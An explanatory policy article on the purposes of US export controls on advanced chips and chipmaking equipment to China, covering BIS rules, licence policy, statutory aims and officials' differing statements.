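# What United States Restrictions on Advanced Chips Are Meant to Achieve, and How Their Purpose Is Read

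## What do the restrictions cover, and how are they made?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and related software and technical help. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials have given differing accounts of what the restrictions are for, and companies, legislators and foreign governments also interpret them differently. Judging between these interpretations takes some knowledge of how companies make chips and how export controls work.

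### Chips, fabs and nodes

A chip (an "integrated circuit" in the regulations) is a piece of silicon, generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of tiny components that store, move and process data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists artificial intelligence (AI), communications products, medical devices and weapons among the uses of more advanced chips. Logic chips perform calculations. Memory chips hold data, either briefly while a processor works on it (DRAM) or long term, even without power (NAND).

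A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It builds the chips up in layers by repeating a cycle of steps. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts away the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed. Other machines clean and inspect the wafer. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of such steps over several months, and errors in a few of them can ruin the batch.

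Engineers call each generation of this process a node and name it in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The number once matched a physical dimension on the chip, but it is now more of a label, with smaller numbers for newer processes that fit more components into the same area. Under the EAR, logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below count as advanced-node, and memory chips have their own thresholds. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, that it cares about size because chips with smaller features run faster, store more data and compute more efficiently. For finished processors, the regulations instead use a score of computing power called total processing performance (TPP).

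Few companies can supply an advanced fab. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs. That is no longer strictly true of the chips, since Chinese fabs now make some at advanced nodes, but those fabs still rely heavily on foreign machines. *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, named the five toolmakers that matter most: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea make most of the world's leading logic chips, while Samsung, SK Hynix (also South Korean) and the American firm Micron dominate memory. Each new generation costs billions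 of dollars to develop, and toolmakers refine their machines with the fabs that buy them, so newcomers lack both the money and the years of data.

This concentration gives export controls their force. A fab needs nearly every type of machine to run a production line, so a government that withholds one type can hold back the whole line. The Dutch government, for instance, has blocked ASML from exporting its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, this alone should in principle keep Chinese fabs from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes.

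### One etching machine on its way to China

A US company with an order for an etching machine from a fab in China begins by classifying the machine. Every entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment; high-performance AI chips fall under 3A090. Each entry also has one or more reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. BIS controls the most capable chipmaking machines for reasons that include "regional stability", and the company needs a licence to export them to any Chinese buyer. A simpler etcher may fall under 3B991, an entry with only an anti-terrorism control, which by itself affects a handful of destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

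The simpler machine may still need a licence, because BIS also regulates by end use. It does so in section 744.23 of the EAR, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. As the section stood in 2025, an exporter needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knew the item would help make chips at a Chinese facility that produced advanced-node chips. An exporter that did not know the fab's node still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. So the company would need a licence under this section to send the simple etcher to a fab whose node it had never asked about, but not to one it knew made only older chips. The EAR definition of "knowledge", quoted in staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may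 infer from a person's willful avoidance of the facts.

Next the company checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence that is usually hard to get. According to *What’s in the Commerce Department’s Recent Export Controls on Technology* (Kannan and Rizvi, 2022), in October 2022 BIS attached a new label, "footnote 4", to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including universities and national supercomputing centres. This brought many foreign-made goods bound for them under US control. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular transaction, or exports to a particular customer, now need a licence. It can do this by telephone, with written notice to follow within two working days. A written notice of this kind is known in the trade as an is-informed letter.

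If the machine needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which decides under a licence review policy, the published standard for that kind of application. Section 744.23 contained three such standards in 2025. BIS applied a presumption of denial if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It applied a presumption of approval if the buyer was from the United States or a listed friendly country, such as a South Korean firm with a fab in China, and no Chinese company held a majority of it. BIS reviewed some other applications case by case, including those for which an uncontrolled foreign machine could do the same job. BIS could therefore approve an etcher for one fab in a Chinese city and deny an identical one for a neighbouring fab because the fabs had different owners.

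This last step is better evidence of what officials want than the licence requirement itself, because BIS could keep the requirement and approve every application or none. In January 2026, BIS left the requirement for certain AI chips in place and changed only the review standard, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that applications that had faced a presumption of denial now get case-by-case review with strict conditions. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may also review applications, and an interagency committee takes up disagreements.

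A company that moves its factory abroad may still have to follow these steps. Under a foreign direct product rule, BIS extends US controls to goods made outside the United States with US technology, software or equipment. Kannan and Rizvi explain that each such rule has two tests. An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The other test depends on where the item is going or who will use it. An etcher built in Malaysia can meet both, and so can a processor that a Taiwanese fab makes for a Chinese customer, since advanced fabs everywhere use some American tools. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added rules of this type for chipmaking equipment but exempted machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments run their own controls.

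Since October 2022, US citizens and companies have also needed a licence to ship or service many items for advanced-node fabs in China, even items with no American content. The ordinary prohibition had applied only to people who knew that their work supported a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries had made this hard to know, so it dropped the knowledge requirement for the most advanced fabs.

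### The purposes Congress wrote down

BIS gets its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress opened the Act with a statement of policy, now section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The first paragraph of that statement allows controls on exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and harm US national security. Later paragraphs cover weapons proliferation, terrorism, the defence industrial base, human rights and international commitments. Congress also wrote that controls should "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States". That purpose concerns military strength relative to other countries, and an official could invoke it without pointing to any particular weapon. In the same section, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science,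 technology, engineering and manufacturing.

These purposes can conflict over a single sale. In a Chinese advanced-node fab, the etching machine may help make chips for missiles or for modelling nuclear explosions, which are BIS's own examples, so the first purpose favours refusing the sale. But Congress also wrote that US leadership "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets", and toolmakers use sales of their current machines to pay for the next generation. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports the House committee's finding that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five main toolmakers in 2024. That was nearly 39% of the five firms' combined sales and 66% more than in 2022, and the purchases were legal. The committee also found that Japanese and Dutch firms had sold to some Chinese chipmakers that American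 firms could not supply. In such a case the Chinese fab still gets its machine and the American firm loses the revenue, so the refusal serves neither purpose. Congress noted in the Act that unilateral controls on widely available goods generally work less well, and it told the executive branch to seek allied cooperation.

The leadership purpose can also favour refusal. A toolmaker's sale today may equip a fab that will compete with American chipmakers in a few years, and a wider Chinese supply of chips would help Chinese AI companies compete with American ones. An official may therefore see no conflict between refusing the sale and preserving leadership, even though a toolmaker's lawyer, citing the same paragraph, sees an obvious one. Congress did not rank the purposes. It required officials to consider the economic impact fully, to restrict exports only as far as necessary, and to use their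 authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives". That last standard is demanding if taken literally, but it gives officials no guidance on choosing between the objectives.

The statute therefore offers some support for several readings of the chip controls. The paragraphs about military potential and human rights support the military-use aim, which is to keep chips out of weapons, military computing and surveillance. Defenders of the widest-lead aim, which is to keep China as far behind as possible in chips and AI whatever the use, can cite the language on military superiority and technological leadership. The language on global competitiveness fits the dependence aim, which is to let some sales continue so that Chinese buyers stay reliant on US technology. The bargaining aim, which is to use the controls partly to gain trade concessions or revenue, has the least support. Congress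 mentioned neither concessions nor revenue in the list, although its phrase about carrying out US foreign policy is broad enough to cover many purposes.

### Rules first, comments afterwards

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect, and a company that thinks the final rule is unlawful can sue. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts export controls from the general provisions on public comment and judicial review. The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, licensing decisions were final under the previous law, and courts could not review BIS's rules under the usual procedures.

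BIS usually asks for comments, but only after issuing interim final rules, which take effect at once or within days. It released the first chip controls on 7 October 2022, and some provisions applied that day, before the official text appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October. The comment period ran until 12 December. BIS said the "urgent need" to counter China's actions ruled out the slower procedure available for emerging technologies. It replied to the comments in October 2023, ten months after the comment period closed, in two further interim final rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on chips and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) on equipment.

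BIS issued the latest rule in the same way, but even faster. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and put it into force on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The House had already passed a bill to control remote access to chips, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, but BIS did not have to wait for the Senate. BIS may not have written the rule itself, since its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

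With an ordinary rule, outsiders can compare the draft with the final version and see which objections led the agency to make changes, but an interim final rule gives them only the finished text and an official explanation, both released after the decision. Congress may have a fuller account. Section 4821 requires the President to notify one committee in each house before amending the EAR and to explain the "intent and rationale", but it does not require anyone to publish that explanation.

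A published rule does not always reflect current policy. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives 15 May as the main compliance date. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but most of the text remained in the regulations until November 2026. The equipment package of December 2024 also came late in a presidency. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the first Trump administration, too, made major changes to chip controls in its final months.

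The main measures, by date:

- 7 October 2022: BIS imposes controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS revises the chip and equipment rules and, as National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) records, adds 13 organisations to the Entity List.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and new foreign direct product rules.
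- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration declines to enforce.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves certain AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect, with new licence requirements for five more countries.

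## What did officials say the October 2022 controls were meant to achieve?

Many accounts of the October 2022 controls begin with a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, gave on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the controls. He spoke at a technology summit hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. The speech, which the White House published, was mostly about research funding, skilled immigration and alliances. It included only a few short paragraphs on export controls, but in them Sullivan dropped a long-standing policy.

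### The end of the "sliding scale"

Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this no longer suited the times, and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Under a sliding scale, officials loosen the limit as technology advances. If they let Chinese fabs buy machines two generations behind the best, they raise the limit by one generation each time the leading fabs adopt a new process, and the gap stays at two. If officials instead never raise the limit, and Chinese firms cannot get past it on their own, the gap grows with every advance, from two generations to five after three advances.

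Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and said leadership in each was a national security imperative. He valued computing for science and economic growth as well as for military modernisation, and he did not tie the lead to any particular weapon. He also said that the controls the United States and its allies had placed on Russia that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He argued that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" that would "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken their forces. An official who thinks this way may value controls for the harm they do to an adversary as well as for the goods they withhold.

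### What BIS gave as its reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its purpose more narrowly on 7 October. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said the rules would restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". BIS did not mention keeping a large lead in the press release or in the background section of the rule's preamble.

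In that background section, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens. As evidence, it cited the 28 organisations whose restrictions it was tightening. Four had worked with supercomputers that US officials believed China used in nuclear explosive activities. Five had military ties and worked on exascale computing, the fastest class of supercomputer, and seven had supported the armed forces or weapons programmes. The bureau also quoted a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

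In one sentence, BIS went further than these examples, writing that China's ability to make such chips domestically would itself be contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests, with no condition about who would use them. Taken literally, this would justify refusing machines to a Chinese fab that made chips only for phones. But at the end of the same section, BIS said it intended to limit China's ability to make chips "for uses that are contrary" to those interests, which would make the fab's customers relevant.

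BIS cited military-civil fusion, the merging of China's military and civilian industries, to explain why rules with a military purpose covered the whole country. By this argument, any advanced Chinese fab could supply the military. BIS also cited this merging when it restricted work by US citizens and companies.

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export rules, combined Sullivan's language with BIS's reasons at a public briefing on 13 October. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, cited Sullivan's speech, repeated that the United States must seek as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips, and said the new measures were meant to achieve this. She then gave the military and human rights reasons, added AI-driven disinformation, and said these were the considerations "on which this rule is based". She presented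 the lead as a way of meeting security threats, whereas Sullivan came closer to treating it as a goal in itself.

Her audience noticed the goal of a US lead. The law firm Arnold & Porter told clients in *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) that BIS had described the controls as a new approach reflecting Sullivan's remarks. AJOT's report on the call, *Biden's chip export controls designed to give US an advantage, official says*, opened with that goal and put the military concerns after it.

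Kendler also said that BIS had "scoped these measures narrowly", meaning that they covered few products, since for those products they applied to everyone in China. When a company asked how BIS had defined AI, she replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. So an exporter could not avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip would do harmless work. On 2 November, in a second *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she told an advisory committee that BIS had acted on security and foreign policy grounds, "not economic considerations". She added that, because of military-civil fusion, the limits above the thresholds applied to every organisation in China, whether or not BIS had put it on the Entity List.

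### Estevez takes questions

Estevez gave a longer explanation on 27 October at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "Our actions are purely about national security," he said, according to CNAS's transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He denied that BIS wanted the "economic destruction of China". He said the targets were chips for the best sensors, guided weapons and radar evasion, along with AI that China was already using against its own population. He had no objection to Chinese chips for car airbags.

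Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether BIS had weighed the damage to China's economy, which might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez said this could be a consideration, but national security would trump it. He said nobody had ever asked him to balance controls against trade. His answer is consistent with a military purpose, but it also shows that harm to China's economy would do little to restrain him in pursuing it.

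Estevez was vaguer than Sullivan about the lead. He said the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead: "We're now just trying to keep ahead." That is a weaker goal than the largest possible lead, because a country can keep ahead by a small margin. But when Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the limit on chips would rise as today's best products became ordinary, the transcript has Estevez answering, "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor." The wording is garbled, but he evidently meant that the limit would stay where it was. A fixed limit suits Sullivan's goal, and it also catches more commercial products each year as ordinary chips improve.

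Estevez once came close to stating a bargaining position. He said his review of controls on China would be done "when the Chinese change their behavior". Brendan Bordelon of Politico asked what China would have to do for the United States to lift the controls. Estevez mentioned threats to neighbours, human rights violations, theft of intellectual property and economic coercion, but he offered no terms and said that changing China's behaviour was not his job: "I'm not here as a diplomat."

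### From the small yard to frontier models

Sullivan discussed the controls again at the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023. He said they followed the philosophy of "a small yard and a high fence", meaning strong protection for a few technologies, and would stay focused on those that "could tilt the military balance", according to Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023). In October 2024 he repeated that the yard was small and said the administration was "not looking to expand it needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024), which traces the image to the Obama administration.

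The phrase "small yard, high fence" is compatible with the 2022 speech. The size of the yard is how many technologies officials control, and the size of the lead is how far behind they want China to be in each. An administration could control only advanced chips and still want China to be ten years behind in them. But by 2023 Sullivan was justifying the choice of technologies by their military effect, which is closer to BIS's account than to his own 2022 speech.

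Statements by Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary and Estevez's superior, varied more. In Beijing in August 2023 she told Chinese officials that the United States did not seek "to hold China's economy back", as Fortune (2023) reported. That December, while asking for more money to enforce the AI chip controls, she took a much harder line, as Martin (2023) reported in *'We cannot let China get these chips'*. Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would have commercial uses. *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (Cyprus Mail, 2023), which carried the interview, quotes her ruling out only the most powerful chips, "which would enable China to train their frontier models".

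Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A company may train one for a commercial chatbot, so an official who wants to stop China from training them wants to deny it a general capability. The rest of Raimondo's statement, about letting ordinary commercial sales continue, fits a much milder policy. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) reported that her remarks brought companies' confusion about the goal to a "crescendo". Calonzo and Heijmans (2024) reported that on a visit to the Philippines in March 2024, she again spoke of denying China the best US technology "for their military advancement".

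Raimondo's best-known remark came in her final weeks in office. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an interview by Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*. The quotation is accurate but can mislead out of context, because she was making the case for the CHIPS and Science Act, the $53 billion programme of support for American chipmaking that her department ran. She said that the Act "matters more than export controls". The full article, which Nenni posted in *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, adds that she still thought it important to keep sensitive technologies out of Beijing's hands, but saw export controls as little more than "speed bumps" and said that "the only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them".

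So she doubted that controls could do much, but she still wanted the United States to have a lead, mainly through American investment. The remark is weak evidence that the administration had never wanted to hold China back, because BIS had issued another package of chip controls three weeks earlier.

### Four possible aims

Analysts had separated these purposes before the October rule. In an April 2022 Carnegie report, Bateman gave separate chapters to keeping a military edge over China, leading in strategic industries, and gaining general leverage over China. Officials would write different rules for each of the four aims compared here.

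Estevez and Kendler are the main official advocates of the military-use aim. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) defended it against Beijing's complaint that the controls are meant to hobble China's economy, arguing that the law and policy behind them still focus on military-related technology. Officials with this aim would ideally assess each buyer separately, naming military customers, checking how others use the goods, and letting ordinary businesses buy. They would set thresholds by what weapons and military computing need.

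Sullivan's speech is the main official source for the aim of keeping the widest possible lead, and many analysts use it to interpret the rule. Both CSET and *A Seismic Shift*, from CSIS, quoted him to explain how the government's approach had changed. ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, wrote in 2022 that the controls essentially aimed to "emasculate" China's advanced computing. Officials who want the widest lead would apply limits to the whole country, including civilian firms, and would keep those limits fixed or tighten them as technology advanced.

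Keeping China dependent on American chips was a minor theme in 2022. Sheehan (2025) argues in *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* that sweeping restrictions push competitors into self-sufficiency, and that influence lasts only as long as others rely on you. Sheehan would still keep controls "where security demands it". Officials seeking dependence would regularly raise the performance limits on exports so that the American chips sold in China were always somewhat better than Chinese ones. The sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned would have worked in much this way, whatever its original purpose.

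The claim that officials intend the controls as a bargaining tool comes mostly from critics. In December 2025, after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China, Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues wrote a letter accusing the Commerce Department of handing out "key favors" to the companies whose chief executives best wooed the President (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision*, 2025). Favouring a company is different from trading a control for a concession from Beijing, but either could be expected to change licensing even when the technology and the threat had not changed.

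| Aim | Thresholds | Exemptions | Licence decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Follow the needs of weapons, military computing and surveillance | Civilian buyers whom officials can check | Depend on the user and the risk of diversion |
| Widest lead | Cover the whole country and stay fixed or tighten | Few, mainly for foreign firms that do not strengthen Chinese rivals | Go against Chinese firms even for civilian work |
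| Dependence | Rise with the technology | Wide, for all but the best products | Favour sales that keep Chinese buyers from switching |
| Bargaining | Move with negotiations | Go to those who give something in return | Change with talks or payments |

BIS says officials often cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones. An official who believes this could impose country-wide limits for a purely military reason, so the limits are not clear evidence that the aim was the widest possible lead. Rules that the risk of diversion to military use explains poorly, such as a ban on helping China make equipment for ordinary chips, are more useful for telling the two aims apart.

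Licence decisions are hard to use as a test because approval rates depend partly on whether companies think a sale is worth applying for. Estevez told the CNAS audience that critics were wrong to say BIS approved 95% of licences for China, and that the real figure was closer to 67%. He said the higher figures left out applications that BIS returned with questions and never received back. He also said that companies do not apply when they expect a refusal.

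### Analysts disagree

Gregory Allen, who directed a project on AI governance at CSIS, described the rule in starker terms than BIS had. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, he wrote that the United States had begun strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". He identified four chokeholds, on AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the parts used to build those machines.

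Allen relied on all four parts of the policy to answer an objection from September 2022, when the public knew only that BIS had restricted sales of the best Nvidia and AMD chips. Critics had said that Nvidia's Chinese customers would turn to Chinese designers, who would then have the revenue to catch up. Allen accepted this reasoning but thought the rest of the policy would prevent it. A Chinese designer with new customers would still need a fab, but foreign fabs could not make the restricted chips for it, Chinese fabs could not buy the machines, and Chinese toolmakers could not buy American parts. Allen also wrote that the administration intended to hold the chip benchmarks constant, so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced.

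Allen gave a military explanation for the breadth of the ban, although this sounds like the aim of keeping the widest possible lead. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The National University of Defense Technology built new supercomputers with the banned processors anyway, and Allen blamed indirect sales through shell companies. He concluded that officials had stopped trying to separate military buyers from commercial ones. He also thought that, unlike with Russia, they were not trying to cause a recession in China. Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce, saw a closer parallel with Russia in Sullivan's speech. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he described the new policy as degrading adversaries' battlefield capabilities, with the measures against Russia as its template.

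Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department until 2017 and whose law clients included many of the affected firms, took a position between Allen's and BIS's. In an interview, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang 2022), he called Sullivan's speech "transformational". He explained that traditional controls were based on a link between an item and a weapon, such as a chip hardened against radiation or a frequency used in military radar. The new rule started several steps earlier. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need particular machines, which need people to service them, and BIS now controlled every step. Because the United States had long barred exports to China of items designed for military use, the new rule reached goods whose main uses were commercial. Wolf nevertheless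 saw no sign of a purely economic motive.

Two months later, Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, wrote that the existence of advanced chipmaking in China was a security risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". They described the strategy as freezing China's capabilities in place. Anyone who accepts this view has a military reason to want almost everything required by the goal of keeping the widest possible lead. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) argued that Sullivan's formula had effectively erased the line between civilian and military applications in advanced chips and supercomputing.

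Other critics accepted that officials wanted a lead but thought the controls would shrink it. CSIS's *Export Control* warned of "kneecapping oneself", because American firms would lose revenue that pays for the next generation of technology, while China would gain a reason to develop its own faster. Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, written between the speech and the rule, listed untested assumptions, including that China would struggle to innovate around the controls, that allies would go along, and that foreign firms would not remove American parts from their products. Several former officials worried about allied cooperation. CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* quotes one of them, Eric Hirschhorn, comparing unilateral controls to "damming half the river". War on the Rocks (2023) also warned that foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to supply what American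 firms no longer could.

Rasser and Wolf disputed the claim that Beijing would simply build its own industry, replying that China had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015 and that money alone could not supply the missing skills and components. They also answered the objection that the United States should have waited because AI training runs were growing so fast that its hold over chips would soon matter more. They thought such forecasts unreliable, since researchers might find methods that needed less computing. They conceded that foreign firms might redesign their products to avoid American parts, called this a calculated risk, and said that lasting success depended on the allies. Estevez was more modest about Chinese self-sufficiency, saying BIS had blocked components for Chinese toolmakers "to slow that down".

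Later evidence supports the critics on at least part of this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article on CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, finds that Chinese firms are obtaining banned technologies and also innovating with them. That weakens the hope of halting China's progress, but it matters much less for the goal Estevez described, because a policy can slow a competitor that is still advancing.

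### What the October text fits

In the October 2022 text, the provisions on supercomputers and the 28 listed organisations best fit the aim of preventing military use, because there BIS named users and explained their links to weapons or the armed forces. The country-wide limits on AI chips and advanced fabs directly fit the aim of keeping the widest possible lead, but they fit the military aim only if one accepts BIS's argument about military-civil fusion.

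The restrictions on Chinese toolmakers are harder to explain by military use. As Rasser and Wolf describe them, they covered American items for making chipmaking equipment in China, regardless of the node the equipment served. Chinese fabs could still buy many foreign machines for older chips, and Estevez had said he did not object to those chips. BIS was therefore trying to stop China from building the tools to make chips that BIS was willing to let it make. A policy of preserving the American lead in equipment explains this better than fear of a particular weapon. Kendler confirmed in November that the intent was to restrict Chinese equipment companies, and that the rule as written also covered foreign ones.

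Rasser and Wolf pointed out that Chinese customers could still rent advanced computing from data centres abroad, unless the provider knew that the service was specifically for developing weapons of mass destruction. A government determined to keep China behind in AI, or to keep its military from using powerful chips, would have wanted to close that route, but it stayed largely open until BIS's rule of November 2026. The gap may reflect limits on BIS's legal powers or the difficulty of the task more than its intentions.

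The rule also did not settle whether the thresholds would change. BIS wrote numbers into the regulations with no schedule for revising them, and it asked the public whether "a broader or different scope" was warranted for the chips. Estevez promised a fixed floor three weeks later, in answer to a question, but a successor could abandon that promise without contradicting the rule.

The October text gives little support for the dependence aim. BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers of the best chips and machines, and although it left weaker products on sale, it did not say that it wanted Chinese buyers to rely on them. The bargaining aim has even less support, since BIS named no concession that would lead it to lift the controls. BIS did say in the preamble that it would replace the new chip controls with multilateral ones if a relevant international export control regime adopted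 them. Estevez described the unilateral controls as a "down payment" to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game". To that extent, officials were using the rule to bargain with the governments whose help they wanted, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, rather than with China.

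## What are the equipment controls meant to do to chip fabrication in China?

A ban on selling AI chips to China would achieve little if Chinese fabs could make equally good ones. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the December equipment rule, gives this reason for controlling chipmaking machines, calling production inside China "another means to obtain" advanced chips. The equipment controls therefore back up the chip controls, but that leaves open how much officials were willing to let Chinese fabs do. They may have wanted to stop the fabs at a fixed generation, to let them go further but make few chips, or only to make their progress slower and more expensive.

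### Three lines and what they measure

In October 2022, BIS set a threshold for each main kind of chip, and a Chinese fab falls under the controls if it makes any chip that meets one. The BIS press release lists logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND with 128 layers or more. The regulation is slightly wider for logic, covering fabs whose logic chips either use non-planar transistors or come from a 16/14-nanometre process, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

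A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, determines whether current flows through another part, the channel. In older "planar" transistors the channel lies flat beneath the gate. When engineers shrank these to about 20 nanometres, the gate lost control of the channel and current leaked through switches that should have been off. Chipmakers solved the problem by standing the channel up as a thin fin with the gate on three sides, a change most fabs made at about the 16/14-nanometre generation. In the newest chips the gate surrounds the channel completely. Transistor shape is a useful legal test because it is visible under an electron microscope, whatever a fab calls its process. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave a military reason to care about transistor shape, noting that fully surrounded channels allow 50% faster operation and naturally resist radiation,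 which matters in satellites.

A DRAM chip stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, with the memory cells arranged in a grid. The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines of the grid, so a smaller half-pitch fits more memory on the same area of silicon. In December 2024, BIS rewrote this threshold based on cell area and memory density.

NAND makers found it easier to stack cells than to keep shrinking them, so they measure progress in layers. To build a 128-layer chip, a fab deposits the layers and then etches a vast number of narrow holes down through the stack. This process depends much more on deposition and etching machines than on the finest lithography. The Dutch ban on exporting extreme ultraviolet machines therefore does little to hold back Chinese NAND, so BIS needed controls on other machines.

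BIS set two of its three thresholds, those for logic and NAND, behind what the best Chinese fabs could already make. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019. In July 2022, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a SMIC 7-nanometre-class chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. YMTC, the main Chinese maker of NAND, was already producing 128-layer chips. Rasser and Wolf had described the strategy as freezing China's capabilities in place, but in logic and NAND, BIS also withdrew American supplies from production that had already begun.

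In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, but set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Few machines are unique to one node, so SMIC could still hope for licences for most of what it needed. In 2022 BIS broadened the restriction by dropping the uniqueness test and raising the threshold to 16/14 nanometres.

### A line around a building

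BIS controls the most capable machines by specification, at first through a new entry in 2022, 3B090, which it later folded into 3B001 and 3B002. But most chipmaking machines can serve several nodes. An etcher that one fab uses for 28-nanometre car chips may work well enough at 14 nanometres in another. If BIS controlled etchers only by specification, it would either miss many of those used for advanced chips or cut off the maker of car chips as well.

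This is why BIS also controls by end use. Once a fab makes any chip beyond the limits, the licence requirement covers supplies for its ordinary chips too. According to JD Supra, the requirement extends to EAR99 items, the category for everyday goods with no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, so even a box of air filters can need a licence.

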